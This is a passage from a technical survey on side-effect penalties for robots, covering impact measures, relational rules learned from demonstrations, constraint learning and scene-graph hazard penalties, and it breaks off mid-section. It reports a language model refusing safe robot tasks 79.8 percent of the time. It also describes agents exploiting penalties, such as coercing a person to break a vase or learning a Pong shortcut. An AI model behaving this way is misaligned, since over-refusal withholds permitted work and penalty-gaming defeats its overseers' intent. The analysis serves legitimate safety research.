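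In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), Turner proposed a finer comparison. At each step the agent runs two simulations. In one it takes its next action and then stops, and in the other it stops just before that action. It receives a penalty for effects that appear in the first simulation but not the second, provided that they also occur when it carries out the whole plan. Without this last condition, a robot that planned to push a vase off a table and catch it would be penalized, because the vase would break if the robot stopped after the push.

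Turner designed the comparison so that the agent is not responsible for what people choose to do. This removes the clinginess, but it lets the agent escape the penalty by getting a person to break the vase, even by threatening them. He could not find a way to separate coercion from ordinary influence without making value judgments. He suspected a basic trade-off, in which making the agent responsible for everyone's effects gives it a reason to control people and not doing so gives it a reason to use them.

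Krakovna raised a further difficulty with delayed damage. A robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and several steps later the belt breaks it. By then the vase would break whether or not the robot did anything more, so comparing against a step-by-step baseline shows no new effect. The penalty therefore has to apply when the robot places the vase on the belt. But in a vase factory that may be what the robot should do, so the whitelist would have to include detailed knowledge of what each belt leads to.

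Turner answered that both simulations continue into the future, so the later breakage counts once, against the action that caused it. He conceded that predicting such consequences, including very indirect ones, is a lot to ask. His formal treatment assumes that the agent can model other people and the results of its actions perfectly. For a household robot, the baseline avoids the bad incentives of the simpler penalty, but nobody can compute the resulting penalty exactly.

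### Damage that leaves the class unchanged

Turner shows that whitelisting cannot detect the loss of information. In his example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive can destroy years of work, but the drive is still a hard drive. He also did not see how to represent this loss in a latent space.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) shows more ordinary cases in frames from three failed robot runs. In the first, a robot moving garden furniture tips a cart onto its side and fails to right it. In the second, a bedside cabinet tips over and the lamp on it falls into a gap between pieces of furniture. In the third, chopped food scatters into a sink. The cart, the lamp and the food all arguably keep their class, so a penalty based on classifier labels such as "cart" and "lamp" would be zero.

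The lamp in the gap resembles a case a commenter raised with Turner, in which a robot drops an object where nobody can retrieve it. Turner had at first argued that the agent could mostly move things freely, because harmful movements tend to lead to some other unlisted change. He agreed that the commenter's point was valid and said he had not thought of objects becoming irretrievable.

A designer could add finer classes, such as "upright cart" and "tipped cart", or "drive with files" and "blank drive". This works only where someone has anticipated the damage, so it brings back part of the problem that whitelisting was meant to avoid. Finer classes also lengthen the list of possible permissions. Splitting each of 50 classes in two raises the number of directed changes from 2,450 to 9,900.

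Classes can also change after the owner has approved the list. Suppose the agent sees a tiled floor as one object, and the whitelist does not include floor → tiles. The agent will avoid pulling up the floor. Later it improves its model of the world and sees separate tiles instead of a floor. Removing them no longer turns a floor into anything, so the penalty disappears although the damage is the same. Turner had hoped to require that any new description give the same scores to the same situations. He concluded that this would be hard to prove for a whitelist, even if someone could supply the correct translation between the old objects and the new ones.

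### Turner's later view

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner rejected the premise behind his own proposal. He argued that people judge how much an event matters by how it changes their ability to get what they want, which he calls attainable utility, and not by how much it changes the world. For example, losing one's keys or sight matters a great deal even though it changes few object classes. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would matter to no one, even though the physical change would be enormous.

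He also argued that a measure based on objects depends too much on how someone divides the world into objects. A person who forgot what everything is made of would find a $20,000 bonus just as significant as before. By the same reasoning, when a robot rips up a floor, the owner's loss is the same whether the robot counts one floor or two hundred tiles.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, developed a penalty along these lines. In its basic form, the agent receives

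r(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Q estimates how well the agent could still pursue some other goal afterwards. The formula contains no object classes. The researchers tested it in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules make cells live or die. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects while it completed its task. Nobody had to specify which patterns of cells were worth protecting.

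A commenter on the 2019 post objected that if impact depends on what people want, an agent needs a detailed understanding of human values to measure it, whereas changes of state look easier to calculate. And once an agent has that understanding, a separate measure of impact may add little. Another commenter replied that errors may do less harm in a penalty than in a goal, because maximizing a slightly wrong account of human values could be catastrophic, while using it to limit an agent's effects might not be. Turner answered that his theory described why people find events significant, and that the method he favored would not require learning their values.

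Turner argues convincingly against defining harm as a change of class, since the hard drive and the lost lamp are both counterexamples. The argument is weaker against using class changes as a warning sign, because breaking a vase usually does leave its owner worse off. A penalty based on randomly chosen goals also won't necessarily be higher for breaking an heirloom than for breaking the cheap bowl beside it. The robot still needs information from its owner to learn that difference.

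## Rules with variables, learned from demonstrations

An owner who minds broken vases can give the robot a relational rule, which is a rule stated with variables in place of named objects:

penalize if vase(X) and broken(X)

To apply the rule, the robot substitutes each object in the scene for X. The penalty applies to every object that makes both predicates true, so the rule covers the fourth vase as soon as the scene description includes vase(vase_4). A rule about a named object, such as "penalize if broken(vase_1)", covers only vase 1.

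The short rule describes a state, so a robot that enters a room where a vase already lies in pieces would receive the penalty at every step. Requiring X to be intact before the action and broken afterwards solves this. The designer must also decide whether to subtract the penalty once if any object fits the rule, or once for each object that does. Subtracting it for each object gives the same total as a shared per-object cost.

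### From one broken vase to a rule

A program can produce rules with variables automatically. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) takes rules about particular objects in a demonstration and replaces each object with a variable. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting rules work for any number of objects. These rules choose actions to complete a task, but the same replacement works for penalties.

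Suppose the robot broke vase 1, which was blue, made of glass and standing on table 1. Replacing the names with variables gives a rule against breaking any blue glass vase X that is on some table Y. This rule covers the fourth vase if it looks like the others, but not a brown clay vase. To cover the clay vase, the learner has to drop some conditions, and the examples may not show which ones. All four rules below fit the three original breakages equally well.

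| Penalize if | A fourth blue glass vase | A brown clay vase | A white porcelain teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| vase_1, vase_2 or vase_3 is broken | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| blue(X) and broken(X) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| vase(X) and broken(X) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| fragile(X) and broken(X) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Relational inverse reinforcement learning

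*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for learning a reward with variables from demonstrations. The reward describes a task, such as building a tower in the blocks world. In this standard test problem, an agent moves blocks between stacks and a table. The main predicates are on(X, Y) and clear(X), which means nothing is on top of X.

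The method first learns a score q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, so that the expert's choice gets the highest score. The scores come from relational decision trees, which test conditions with variables, such as whether any block X is on another block Y. The learner builds the trees by boosting, which means adding them one at a time so that each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones.

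These scores rank the actions, but their size means little because adding the same number to every action's score in a given state leaves the ranking unchanged. The method shifts the scores in this way to make the reward they imply easier to represent.

It then treats the shaped scores as long-term values and works backwards to the reward. According to the Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Rearranging gives

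r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × max_b q(s′, b)

where b ranges over the actions available in the next state s′.

Without shaping, the reward can lack any information about the goal. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the expert's action has a score of 1 in every state, each expert action gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, whether or not the tower is finished. If shaping adds 9 to the scores in the finished state and 8 to those in the state one move before it, the best scores in these states become 10 and 9. Staying in the finished state then earns 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the move that leads there earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For these two actions, the reward now depends only on whether the tower is finished.

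Finally, the learner fits a relational regression tree (a decision tree that outputs numbers) to the recovered reward values. The tree's tests contain variables, so it can assign a reward to scenes with any number of blocks.

The learned reward can still be wrong when the number of blocks changes. Suppose the expert's task is to put every block on the table, and training uses four blocks. When all four are on the table, all four are clear, so the learner could learn "exactly four blocks are clear" instead of "no block is on another", since both fit the training data equally well. In a world with five blocks, the first rule rewards the agent for leaving one block on top of another. Counting clear blocks would do no harm if the task were to build a single tower, because a tower of any height has exactly one clear block.

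Training on both four-block and five-block worlds would rule out the counting rule, because no single count describes the goal in both, while "no block is on another" does.

A penalty for broken vases can fail in the same way. In a house with three vases, "penalize if fewer than three vases are intact" fits the data as well as "penalize if any vase is broken". If the owner buys a fourth vase, the robot can break one without a penalty. The faulty rule doesn't name any vase, so variables alone don't prevent the mistake. They let the learner express a rule that covers new objects, but something else has to make it choose that rule over others that fit equally well.

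### Narrowing the choice of rules

Counterexamples can rule out the wrong candidates. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) used a program that searches for rules covering every positive example and no negative one. In the paper's simulation, a robot builds towers with stone at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood. It has to learn which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower and where towers may stand. One learned rule assigns a block B to the lowest level if B is made of stone, whatever its color, shape or name.

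The test used new blocks, new building sites and a tower of four blocks, whereas the tallest tower in training had three. To learn the rules exactly, the program needed an average of 40 examples for the materials, 166 for the definition of a tower and 37 for the sites. With examples picked by hand to rule out more alternatives, 13, 50 and 14 were enough. A robot could sometimes complete the test with rules that were not quite correct, so success at a task is weak evidence that the learner has found the intended rule.

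For a side-effect penalty, a useful counterexample is an object that the robot broke without anyone minding. If the owner is happy for the robot to smash a blue glass bottle at the recycling bank, that example rules out penalties on breaking blue things and glass things. But it also rules out the penalty on breaking fragile things, which was the only rule in the table that protected the teapot. The learner would need an exception for rubbish, which requires a predicate that marks objects as rubbish.

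Borys and Stepanova supplied the predicates, specified which ones each rule could use, and gave the program error-free descriptions of the blocks. (Robots can also learn some predicates, such as spatial relations, from sensor data.) The experiment tested rules for a task and did not include a side-effect penalty.

Designers can also restrict the language in which the learner writes its rules. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into stages, with a logical formula for moving from one stage to the next. The formulas can refer to "all" or "some" objects of a color but cannot include counts, so a learner that has seen two yellow checkpoints cannot write "exactly two yellow checkpoints". The learner was trained with two checkpoints and learned the instruction "visit all yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal". The researchers reused this instruction with four and six checkpoints,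 retraining only the part of the agent that visits them, and the agents learned much faster than from scratch.

In another task, stepping on any of five randomly placed lava cells ended the attempt. The system learned from experience that touching lava means failure, which is closer to a side-effect rule than a rule about visiting checkpoints is. However, a method without variables learned the task about equally well, and the published transfer test covers the yellow checkpoints, not the lava.

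Leaving counts out of the rules prevents one error, but some instructions require them. The rules in *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) could include "all", "some" and exact numbers. The demonstrations showed a simulated ritual in which the host fetched every torch, one or three pieces of bamboo and exactly four pieces of clay. Each kind of object numbered five in the demonstrations and six in the test. "Exactly five torches" would also have fitted the demonstrations, but the learner found the intended rules and applied them correctly to six. This experiment also tested a task rather than a penalty.

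Xie and colleagues also discuss a case where a penalty applies to the right state but is too small. An agent should reach a goal, worth 1, without first entering a bad state, but even the best action carries some risk of entering it. With a discount factor of 0.8, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose the best action when that risk is 10 percent, but the penalty has to exceed 0.48 when the risk is 30 percent. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method trained at the lower risk led to the wrong action at the higher one. Their own method, which learns the order in which states should occur, led to the correct action at both. By the same logic, a penalty for broken vases learned in a tidy house could be too small in a cluttered one, even if it covers every vase.

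### Learning constraints as logical formulas

Some researchers keep the task reward separate and learn only what the agent must not do. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describe each moment of a demonstration with a list of numbers, such as speed and distance to hazards. A one-class decision tree, which learns from examples of acceptable behavior alone, draws boxes around the values the experts produced, and everything outside the boxes is forbidden. The program writes the forbidden region as a logical formula, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever the formula is true.

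Like a whitelist, this forbids many harmless things that the experts simply never did. Baert and colleagues therefore train an agent under the formula and delete any rule that it rarely violates. They reason that experts must have had cause to avoid a place if a reward-seeking agent keeps trying to go there. In their simplest example, this reduces six rules to one, which marks the only area that was really off-limits. Deleting rules this way is risky for side effects, because if no vase stood in the robot's way during training, the robot would rarely violate a rule against breaking vases, and the program would delete it.

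The transfer tests used two simulated robots, Point and Car, and two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to it, both while avoiding hazards. The table shows how Point did at reaching the goal with constraints learned in three settings. The costs come from the true constraints.

| Source of the constraints | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
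| Point pushing a box | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The constraints learned from box-pushing were so strict that the robot earned almost no reward on the goal task. Constraints learned from the goal task were too lenient for box-pushing and raised Point's cost there from 26.2 to 54.5. Amodei and colleagues had suggested learning side effects separately from the task because they may be similar across tasks. In this experiment, the hazards stayed the same, but what the program learned about them depended heavily on the task.

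These formulas contain no object variables. They set limits on the robot's own motion and on sixteen sensor readings, each of which measures how close a hazard is in one direction, so they can apply to a new hazard if the sensor registers it as one.

Because people can read the formulas, they can also notice mistakes. From recordings of drivers on German highways, the program learned sensible limits on speed and following distance. It also learned a rule that pushes the car into the lane to its left under certain conditions. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable, and note that many different sets of constraints can describe the same demonstrations.

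*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints that also involve time, such as "always avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until you have reached a green one". It alternates between two programs. One searches for a formula satisfied by every expert demonstration and violated by as many of the agent's earlier attempts as possible. The other trains an agent to earn the most task reward while obeying that formula. The first program then uses the agent's new attempts to find undesirable behavior that the formula still allows.

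The navigation formulas use the distance to the nearest region of each color, so they apply to any number of regions. The researchers trained on 20 demonstrations and tested in a workspace 1.5 times as large, where the regions differed in number, size and position. In one example, the learned formula closely matched the true one, with a minimum distance to red regions of 0.205 instead of 0.2.

Across four simulated tasks, ILCL violated the true constraint less often than five competing methods. In the settings used for training, its highest violation rate was 32.5 percent, on the task with the red and blue regions. In new settings, its rate reached 63.3 percent on a task in which a gripper inserts a peg while staying in contact with the hole. The training holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, while the test holes tilted by 45 or 90. The competing methods had violation rates above 85.9 percent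 in new settings in all but one case.

The figure of 63.3 percent overstates how wrong the learned rules were. A run counts as a violation if the agent breaks the constraint for even one time step, and the average size of the violations was small. Cho and colleagues also point out that their training method treats the constraint as soft, so the agent sometimes breaks it for more reward. Among runs that fully obeyed one learned formula for the peg task, 11.2 percent violated the true constraint. A robot trained this way can therefore break vases even when its learned rule about them is nearly correct.

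The colored regions test something close to a side-effect penalty, since the agent must avoid certain areas on its way to a goal. But the simulator identified the colors, and the constraint in the peg task concerns how the agent does the task, not damage to other objects.

### A shortcut in Pong

When several rules fit the data, it helps to see which one the agent has learned. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents built for this purpose, called SCoBots. A SCoBot receives a list of objects with their properties and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, using a list of functions that people can edit. It then chooses its action with a decision tree. The experiments test task rewards in Atari games.

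In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBot's tree showed that it chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball is above 99 percent.

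The researchers confirmed this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary neural networks trained on pixels. A common diagnostic highlights the parts of the image that influence a network's choice. It had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had appeared to be playing sensibly.

To correct the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The change was small, but it required a person to read the tree, recognize that the comparison was wrong and know that the game was playable without seeing the opponent. An owner could similarly remove color from the description of vases, unless another rule needs it. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, color distinguishes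 dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), blanking out everything except the objects in an agent's input images can also reduce the shortcut. This change is simpler because the agent still learns from images and doesn't need a full list of objects and relations.

Other shortcuts remain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them no harder than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball moves toward the agent. In a version of a road-crossing game, all the cars are stopped. Every type of agent scored lower overall on the altered games, whereas human players adapted far better. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20 percent.

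The relative positions that Derstroff and colleagues introduced in 2026 made agents more robust to such alterations, but they do not by themselves rule out the Pong shortcut, because the SCoBots relied on a relative position: the height of the opponent's paddle relative to their own. The gains also depend on measuring positions from an object that matters for the decision, which the designers chose by hand for each game.

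## Scene graphs and penalties on pairs of objects

Holding a full cup of coffee above a laptop is dangerous, though each object is harmless by itself on a table. A sum of per-object costs cannot express this danger. Suppose an owner wants the following penalties.

| Held object | Object underneath | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup | Laptop | 10 |
| Full cup | Plate | 0 |
| Dry sponge | Laptop | 0 |
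| Dry sponge | Plate | 0 |

No choice of per-object costs can produce this table. If each penalty were a cost for the held object plus a cost for the object underneath, the top and bottom rows would have the same total as the two middle rows, because each pair of rows contains one cost each for the cup, the laptop, the sponge and the plate. But the top and bottom rows add up to 10, and the middle rows add up to 0.

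### A cost for each edge

In a scene graph, the relation between the cup and the laptop is an edge, and a designer can attach the cost to it:

C(s) = Σ_(i,j) w(a_i, r_ij, a_j)

The sum runs over all edges. a_i and a_j are the attributes of the two objects, r_ij is the relation between them, and w is one function that all edges share. For the coffee example, w(X, relation, Y) is 10 if X holds liquid, the relation is "above" and Y is electronic, and 0 otherwise. The edges have a direction, so carrying the laptop over the cup adds no penalty.

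This cost can cover a new liquid container and a new electronic device at the same time. Suppose the robot learned w from cups and laptops and now carries a soup ladle over a game console. If the scene description marks the ladle as holding liquid and the console as electronic, w returns 10, although neither object appeared in training. A table of forbidden pairs would need 48 entries for six containers and eight devices, and someone would have to fill in 15 more to add the ladle and the console.

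The learner still has to apply the penalty to liquids and electronics, rather than to one particular cup and laptop or to laptops in general. The next section discusses these mistakes.

This penalty applies when there is only a risk of a side effect, such as coffee above a laptop, whereas a penalty for a broken vase applies after the damage. If the robot receives a penalty of 10 at every time step the cup is above the laptop, crossing in one step instead of three reduces the total from 30 to 10. The robot therefore has an incentive to rush the cup across, which makes a spill more likely. A designer can remove this incentive by forbidding the space above the laptop, or reduce it by limiting the robot's speed nearby.

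### Finding relations in camera images

Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, survey how robots build these graphs from sensor data. Typically a depth camera records a color and a distance for every pixel, and a segmentation model outlines each object in the image. The software then converts the outlined pixels into points in space. A pixel at position (x, y) with depth d becomes the point

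p = d × K⁻¹ × (x, y, 1)

where the matrix K describes the camera's focal length and image center. The points belonging to one object form a point cloud, which the software combines with views from other angles.

A program can calculate simple relations from boxes drawn around these point clouds. For example, it can treat the cup as above the laptop if the cup's box is higher and the two boxes overlap when seen from overhead. For other relations, researchers train a network to classify pairs of objects or use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

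In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. A vision-language model proposes the objects and relations in an image. The researchers consider the model's spatial judgments unreliable, so their software recalculates relations such as "in", "on" and "near" from the depth data. Functional relations are harder to correct this way. As Rotondi and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell from a light switch's appearance which lamp it controls.

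### Teaching a robot what "above" means

People can also teach a robot a relation by example. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this with few labels, before vision-language models were common in robotics. Learning "above" directly from point clouds takes thousands of labeled examples. The method instead starts in a simulator, where each object's exact position, orientation and size are known.

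A person views pairs of objects in a simulator and labels each scene 1 if one object is above the other and 0 if not. A small neural network learns the concept from the objects' positions and sizes. Since random placement rarely puts one object above another, the robot also asks for labels on scenes where the network's prediction is uncertain and on variations of earlier positive examples. It can also ask general questions, such as whether the objects' size matters, and drop inputs that the person calls irrelevant.

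The small network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes. A larger network trains on those labels, but takes only the point clouds that a camera would record as input. The robot can therefore use the larger network outside the simulator, where it has no exact positions.

Bobu and colleagues tested nine concepts, including "above", "near" and "upright". After 500 labels, which a person would need about ten minutes to give, the larger network classified at least 80 percent of test scenes correctly in most cases. A network trained on point clouds with only the original labels eventually reached about 70 percent on "above" and "near". It did no better than chance on the six concepts that depend on an object's shape, such as which side of a mug is the front. The labels came from a simulated person. Random errors in up to 10 percent of them did limited harm, but errors in 25 percent made the learned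 concepts much worse.

The researchers also tried the concepts on a real robot arm with objects it had never encountered. They report that the arm found good positions for these objects, but give no success rate. Failures could occur when something hid a large part of an object, and the arm sometimes knocked the object it was moving into the other one.

Another of their tests better shows how such a concept would work inside a penalty. They searched for object positions that the network rated highly and checked whether the true concept applied there. It did in more than half of cases, compared with barely a tenth for several concepts learned without the intermediate step. A robot that minimizes a penalty also searches, but for positions with a low rating, and is likely to find ones where the network is wrong. Accuracy on a fixed set of test scenes can therefore make a learned relation look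 more reliable than it will be in use.

The method teaches a robot to recognize a relation, such as "above", but not what penalty to give it. Even perfect recognition of "above" would not, by itself, make the robot keep coffee away from that position.

### Forbidden relations from language models

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to decide which relations between objects are dangerous. Their system maps the scene and labels each object from a fixed list of categories. It then queries GPT-4o about the object in the robot's hand paired with each object around it. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model's output is that the robot should not hold the cup above the laptop, should be cautious near the laptop, and should not rotate the cup. The robot may move a dry sponge over the laptop freely.

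Asking only about the held object keeps the number of questions manageable. With 17 other objects and the paper's 12 spatial relations, the system needs 17 × 12 = 204 questions about positions, not counting repeats. But this restriction misses changes in the relations between objects the robot is not holding, such as when the robot pulls a tablecloth and a cup slides toward a laptop.

A safety filter enforces the answers as hard limits rather than as penalties subtracted from a reward. For each forbidden region, it calculates a number h, which is 0 at the boundary and grows with distance from it. Among the movements that don't make h fall too fast, the filter picks the one closest to the intended movement. In one demonstration, h could fall at a rate of at most h², which is 4 at h = 2, 0.25 at h = 0.5, and 0 at the boundary. When caution was called for, the limit was a quarter of h².

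In 40 test runs on a real robot, the filter prevented every violation of the constraints. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the robot spent 41.9 percent of the time violating a constraint when it moved a cup of water around a laptop and books. The language model had generated the constraints, so the result shows that the filter enforces them but doesn't show whether the list of constraints is right.

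To check the list, Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 constraints that they considered correct. When they asked about one pair at a time, GPT-4o found 99 percent of these constraints, and 60 percent of those it proposed were correct. At these rates, if there were 50 true constraints, it would find nearly all of them and add about 33 unnecessary ones. Asking for the whole list at once lowered the figures to 78 and 29 percent. They adjusted the prompt until it worked well enough on their validation data, so GPT-4o could be less accurate in a new home.

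A label such as "cup" leaves out much of what a camera can see. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier system for this and gives a vision-language model the image and the task instruction. The model first decides whether to refuse the task, as it should if told to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it lists hazards in a form such as (cup, laptop, spill_hazard, avoid_above).

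The software turns "avoid_above" into a region by extending the laptop's point cloud upward into a pillar. It smooths the pillar into a density ρ and calculates

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

where ρ_ref is the density at the pillar's surface and κ sets how far its influence reaches. Γ is below 1 inside the pillar and above 1 outside. With κ = 2, a point where the density is about 7.4 times lower than at the surface has Γ = 1 + 2/2 = 2. The program checks several points on a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, because the cup's rim may enter the pillar while the gripper is still outside.

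The researchers asked the models for hazards in two ways, with an ordinary prompt and by requiring them to choose from a fixed set of functions such as "avoid_above". The table shows the percentage of hazards each model missed.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2 | 41.5 |
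| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 23.6 |

The functions helped the three models that missed the most hazards with an ordinary prompt, but made the other four miss more. They also stopped GPT-4o from refusing safe tasks, which it had done 79.8 percent of the time. The stronger models may miss some hazards because they have to fit each one into a few predefined relations, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

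Researchers can also keep the rules in a written library that people can inspect. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of 93 rules, and a trained model selects those that apply to the current task and scene. In 150 new situations, the model selected 37.5 percent of the rules that applied, and 40.2 percent of its selections were correct. When the same number of rules was chosen by how closely their text matched the situation, only 24.3 percent of the applicable rules were found. A second model therefore checks the finished plan before the robot acts. Depending on its size and version, this second model judged 90.0 to 97.7 percent of test plans correctly. Choosing the relevant rules in advance seems to be much harder than judging whether a particular plan is safe.

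### A hand-written rule for fragile neighbors

Some systems use the graph to adjust the robot's movements directly. In *Agentic RAG-VLM*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), a vision-language model describes a tabletop as a graph with 16 types of relation. Each object has a fragility score, such as 0.9 for a wine glass, 0.8 for a glass vase and 0.3 for a ceramic cup. Before the robot grasps something, a program checks for fragile objects nearby. If one is within 0.10 m, a rule multiplies the grip force by 0.8, raises the approach by 30 mm and shifts its direction away from that object.

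Suppose the robot plans to pick up a mug with a force of 10 newtons, approaching from a height of 100 mm. If a wine glass stands 5 cm away, the rule changes the plan to 8 newtons and 130 mm. If the glass is 11 cm away, the rule changes nothing because it has a sharp cutoff.

A separate recovery rule, which raises the grip force by 20 percent each time the mug slips, can undo part of this protection. After one slip the force is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original value, and after a second it can reach 1.15. The robot then grips harder than it would have without any rule about fragile neighbors, even though the wine glass is still nearby.

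Chen and colleagues tested the system in simulation on four tasks that required reasoning about surroundings or the right way to grip a tool. It succeeded in 64.2 percent of attempts, compared with 25.0 percent without the scene graph. In another comparison, adding the constraint rules to the graph left task success at 58.3 percent but raised the share of constraints that the robot satisfied from 0 to 75 percent. Overall success fell from 84.4 to 54.4 percent on kinds of objects missing from the system's database. That figure measures grasping, so it does not show how well the fragility rule works on new kinds of objects.

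### Written rules and penalties learned from people

The systems differ in where the judgment that something is harmful comes from.

| Work | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rules that the researchers wrote |
| Brunke and colleagues | A language model |
| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | A vision-language model |
| Wu and colleagues | Written rules, with human annotations of where each applies |
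| Bobu and colleagues | None, since people label only the relation |

None of these systems learns from its owner how bad a particular relation is. The selector that Wu and colleagues trained comes closest, but its annotations record which rules apply, not how bad a violation is.

Written rules and language models can protect the game console from the ladle before anyone has spilled anything. Language models can also write rules with variables. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a language model starts from six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone, and writes specific rules for the objects present. One is "never touch a person if you are holding knife_X", where X can be 1 or 2. If a third knife arrives later, the model has to update the rule.

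These rules don't account for a particular owner's circumstances. One laptop may hold the only copy of a thesis while another is waiting to be recycled, and a language model doesn't have that information. The owner's feedback could supply it, but learning w from feedback alone would take a lot of feedback. If ten attributes can describe each object and there are 12 relations, w needs values for 10 × 12 × 10 = 1,200 combinations. A sensible compromise would be to take initial values from a language model and let the owner correct them, but these papers do not test that approach.

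### When the graph is wrong

An edge appears only if the robot detects both objects and the relation between them. If each of the three detections succeeds with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, the edge appears with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. In the other 27 percent of cases, the robot receives no penalty for holding the cup above the laptop, however large the owner makes that penalty, as with an undetected vase.

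Edges can also go missing because the robot has turned away. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot is about to water a plant beside a power strip that it saw earlier but can no longer see. Their system, SafeMem, keeps objects in the graph after they leave the camera's view, and a language model checks each planned action against the graph. SafeMem completed 59 percent of simulated household tasks safely, compared with 21 percent when the checker used camera observations without the graph. Counting unsafe completions as well, SafeMem completed 79 percent and the version without the graph completed 75 percent, so about a quarter of the tasks SafeMem completed were unsafe.

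Even this memory loses some edges. When the robot moves an object, SafeMem deletes that object's relations to anything out of view, because they may no longer hold. The cup in the robot's hand is therefore the object most likely to lack an edge to a laptop behind the robot.

A wrong attribute does similar damage. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (Cuzzocrea, Iannotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that has to remove two boxes from on top of a third. It pushes the sturdy blue box and carefully lifts the green one, which the graph marks as fragile. If the labels were swapped, it could push the fragile box. The vision-language model described the scene correctly in 90 percent of calls in this task and 78 percent in a longer one. These figures also include errors in objects and relations, so they don't give an error rate for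 fragility alone.

A camera cannot detect every attribute. Rotondi and colleagues mention a metal bottle that looks the same full or empty. A scene graph can record that the bottle is full after the robot fills it, but if someone else filled it, the robot may treat the bottle as safe to carry over a laptop.

An accurate graph can also lack the relation that matters. Cuzzocrea and colleagues' graph has four relations ("on top of", "right of", "in front of" and "grasped by"), none of which shows whether a gripper fits between two boxes. In three scenarios with boxes side by side, a planner with only these relations failed all 60 runs. Adding measurements of free space and reach raised success to 75, 70 and 35 percent. These runs tested task success, but a penalty has the same limit. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system has five relations, including "avoid_collision" but not "avoid_near", so it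 has no direct way to keep a candle a safe distance from a curtain. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot safety, objects more broadly to short lists of forbidden pairs, because many hazards depend on physical relations specific to the task.

Adding more relations between pairs does not help when the harm depends on three objects. If the robot carries the cup on a deep tray, the tray will catch a spill, but the graph still contains "cup above laptop", so the penalty remains 10. A designer could cancel it with a weight of −10 on "tray above laptop", but the robot would then earn a reward for holding an empty tray above the laptop. A rule with three variables can express the exception, but there are more combinations to check. Twenty objects make 1,140 groups of three, compared with 190 pairs.

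## Matching an unfamiliar object to a known one by purpose

A robot that has only learned not to break vases has no learned cost for breaking a porcelain teapot. One way to supply that cost is to keep the cost function unchanged and list the teapot as a vase in its input. Choosing the right match by appearance is difficult, because a bowling pin looks more like a slim vase than a teapot does, but people don't mind if a pin falls over.

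Amin and colleagues' method, GIFT, matches objects by purpose. A language model first infers why a person preferred certain behavior in the demonstrations. When the robot later encounters new objects, the model uses that reason to match each one to a training object, if any fits, while the reward stays the same.

### Inferring the intent

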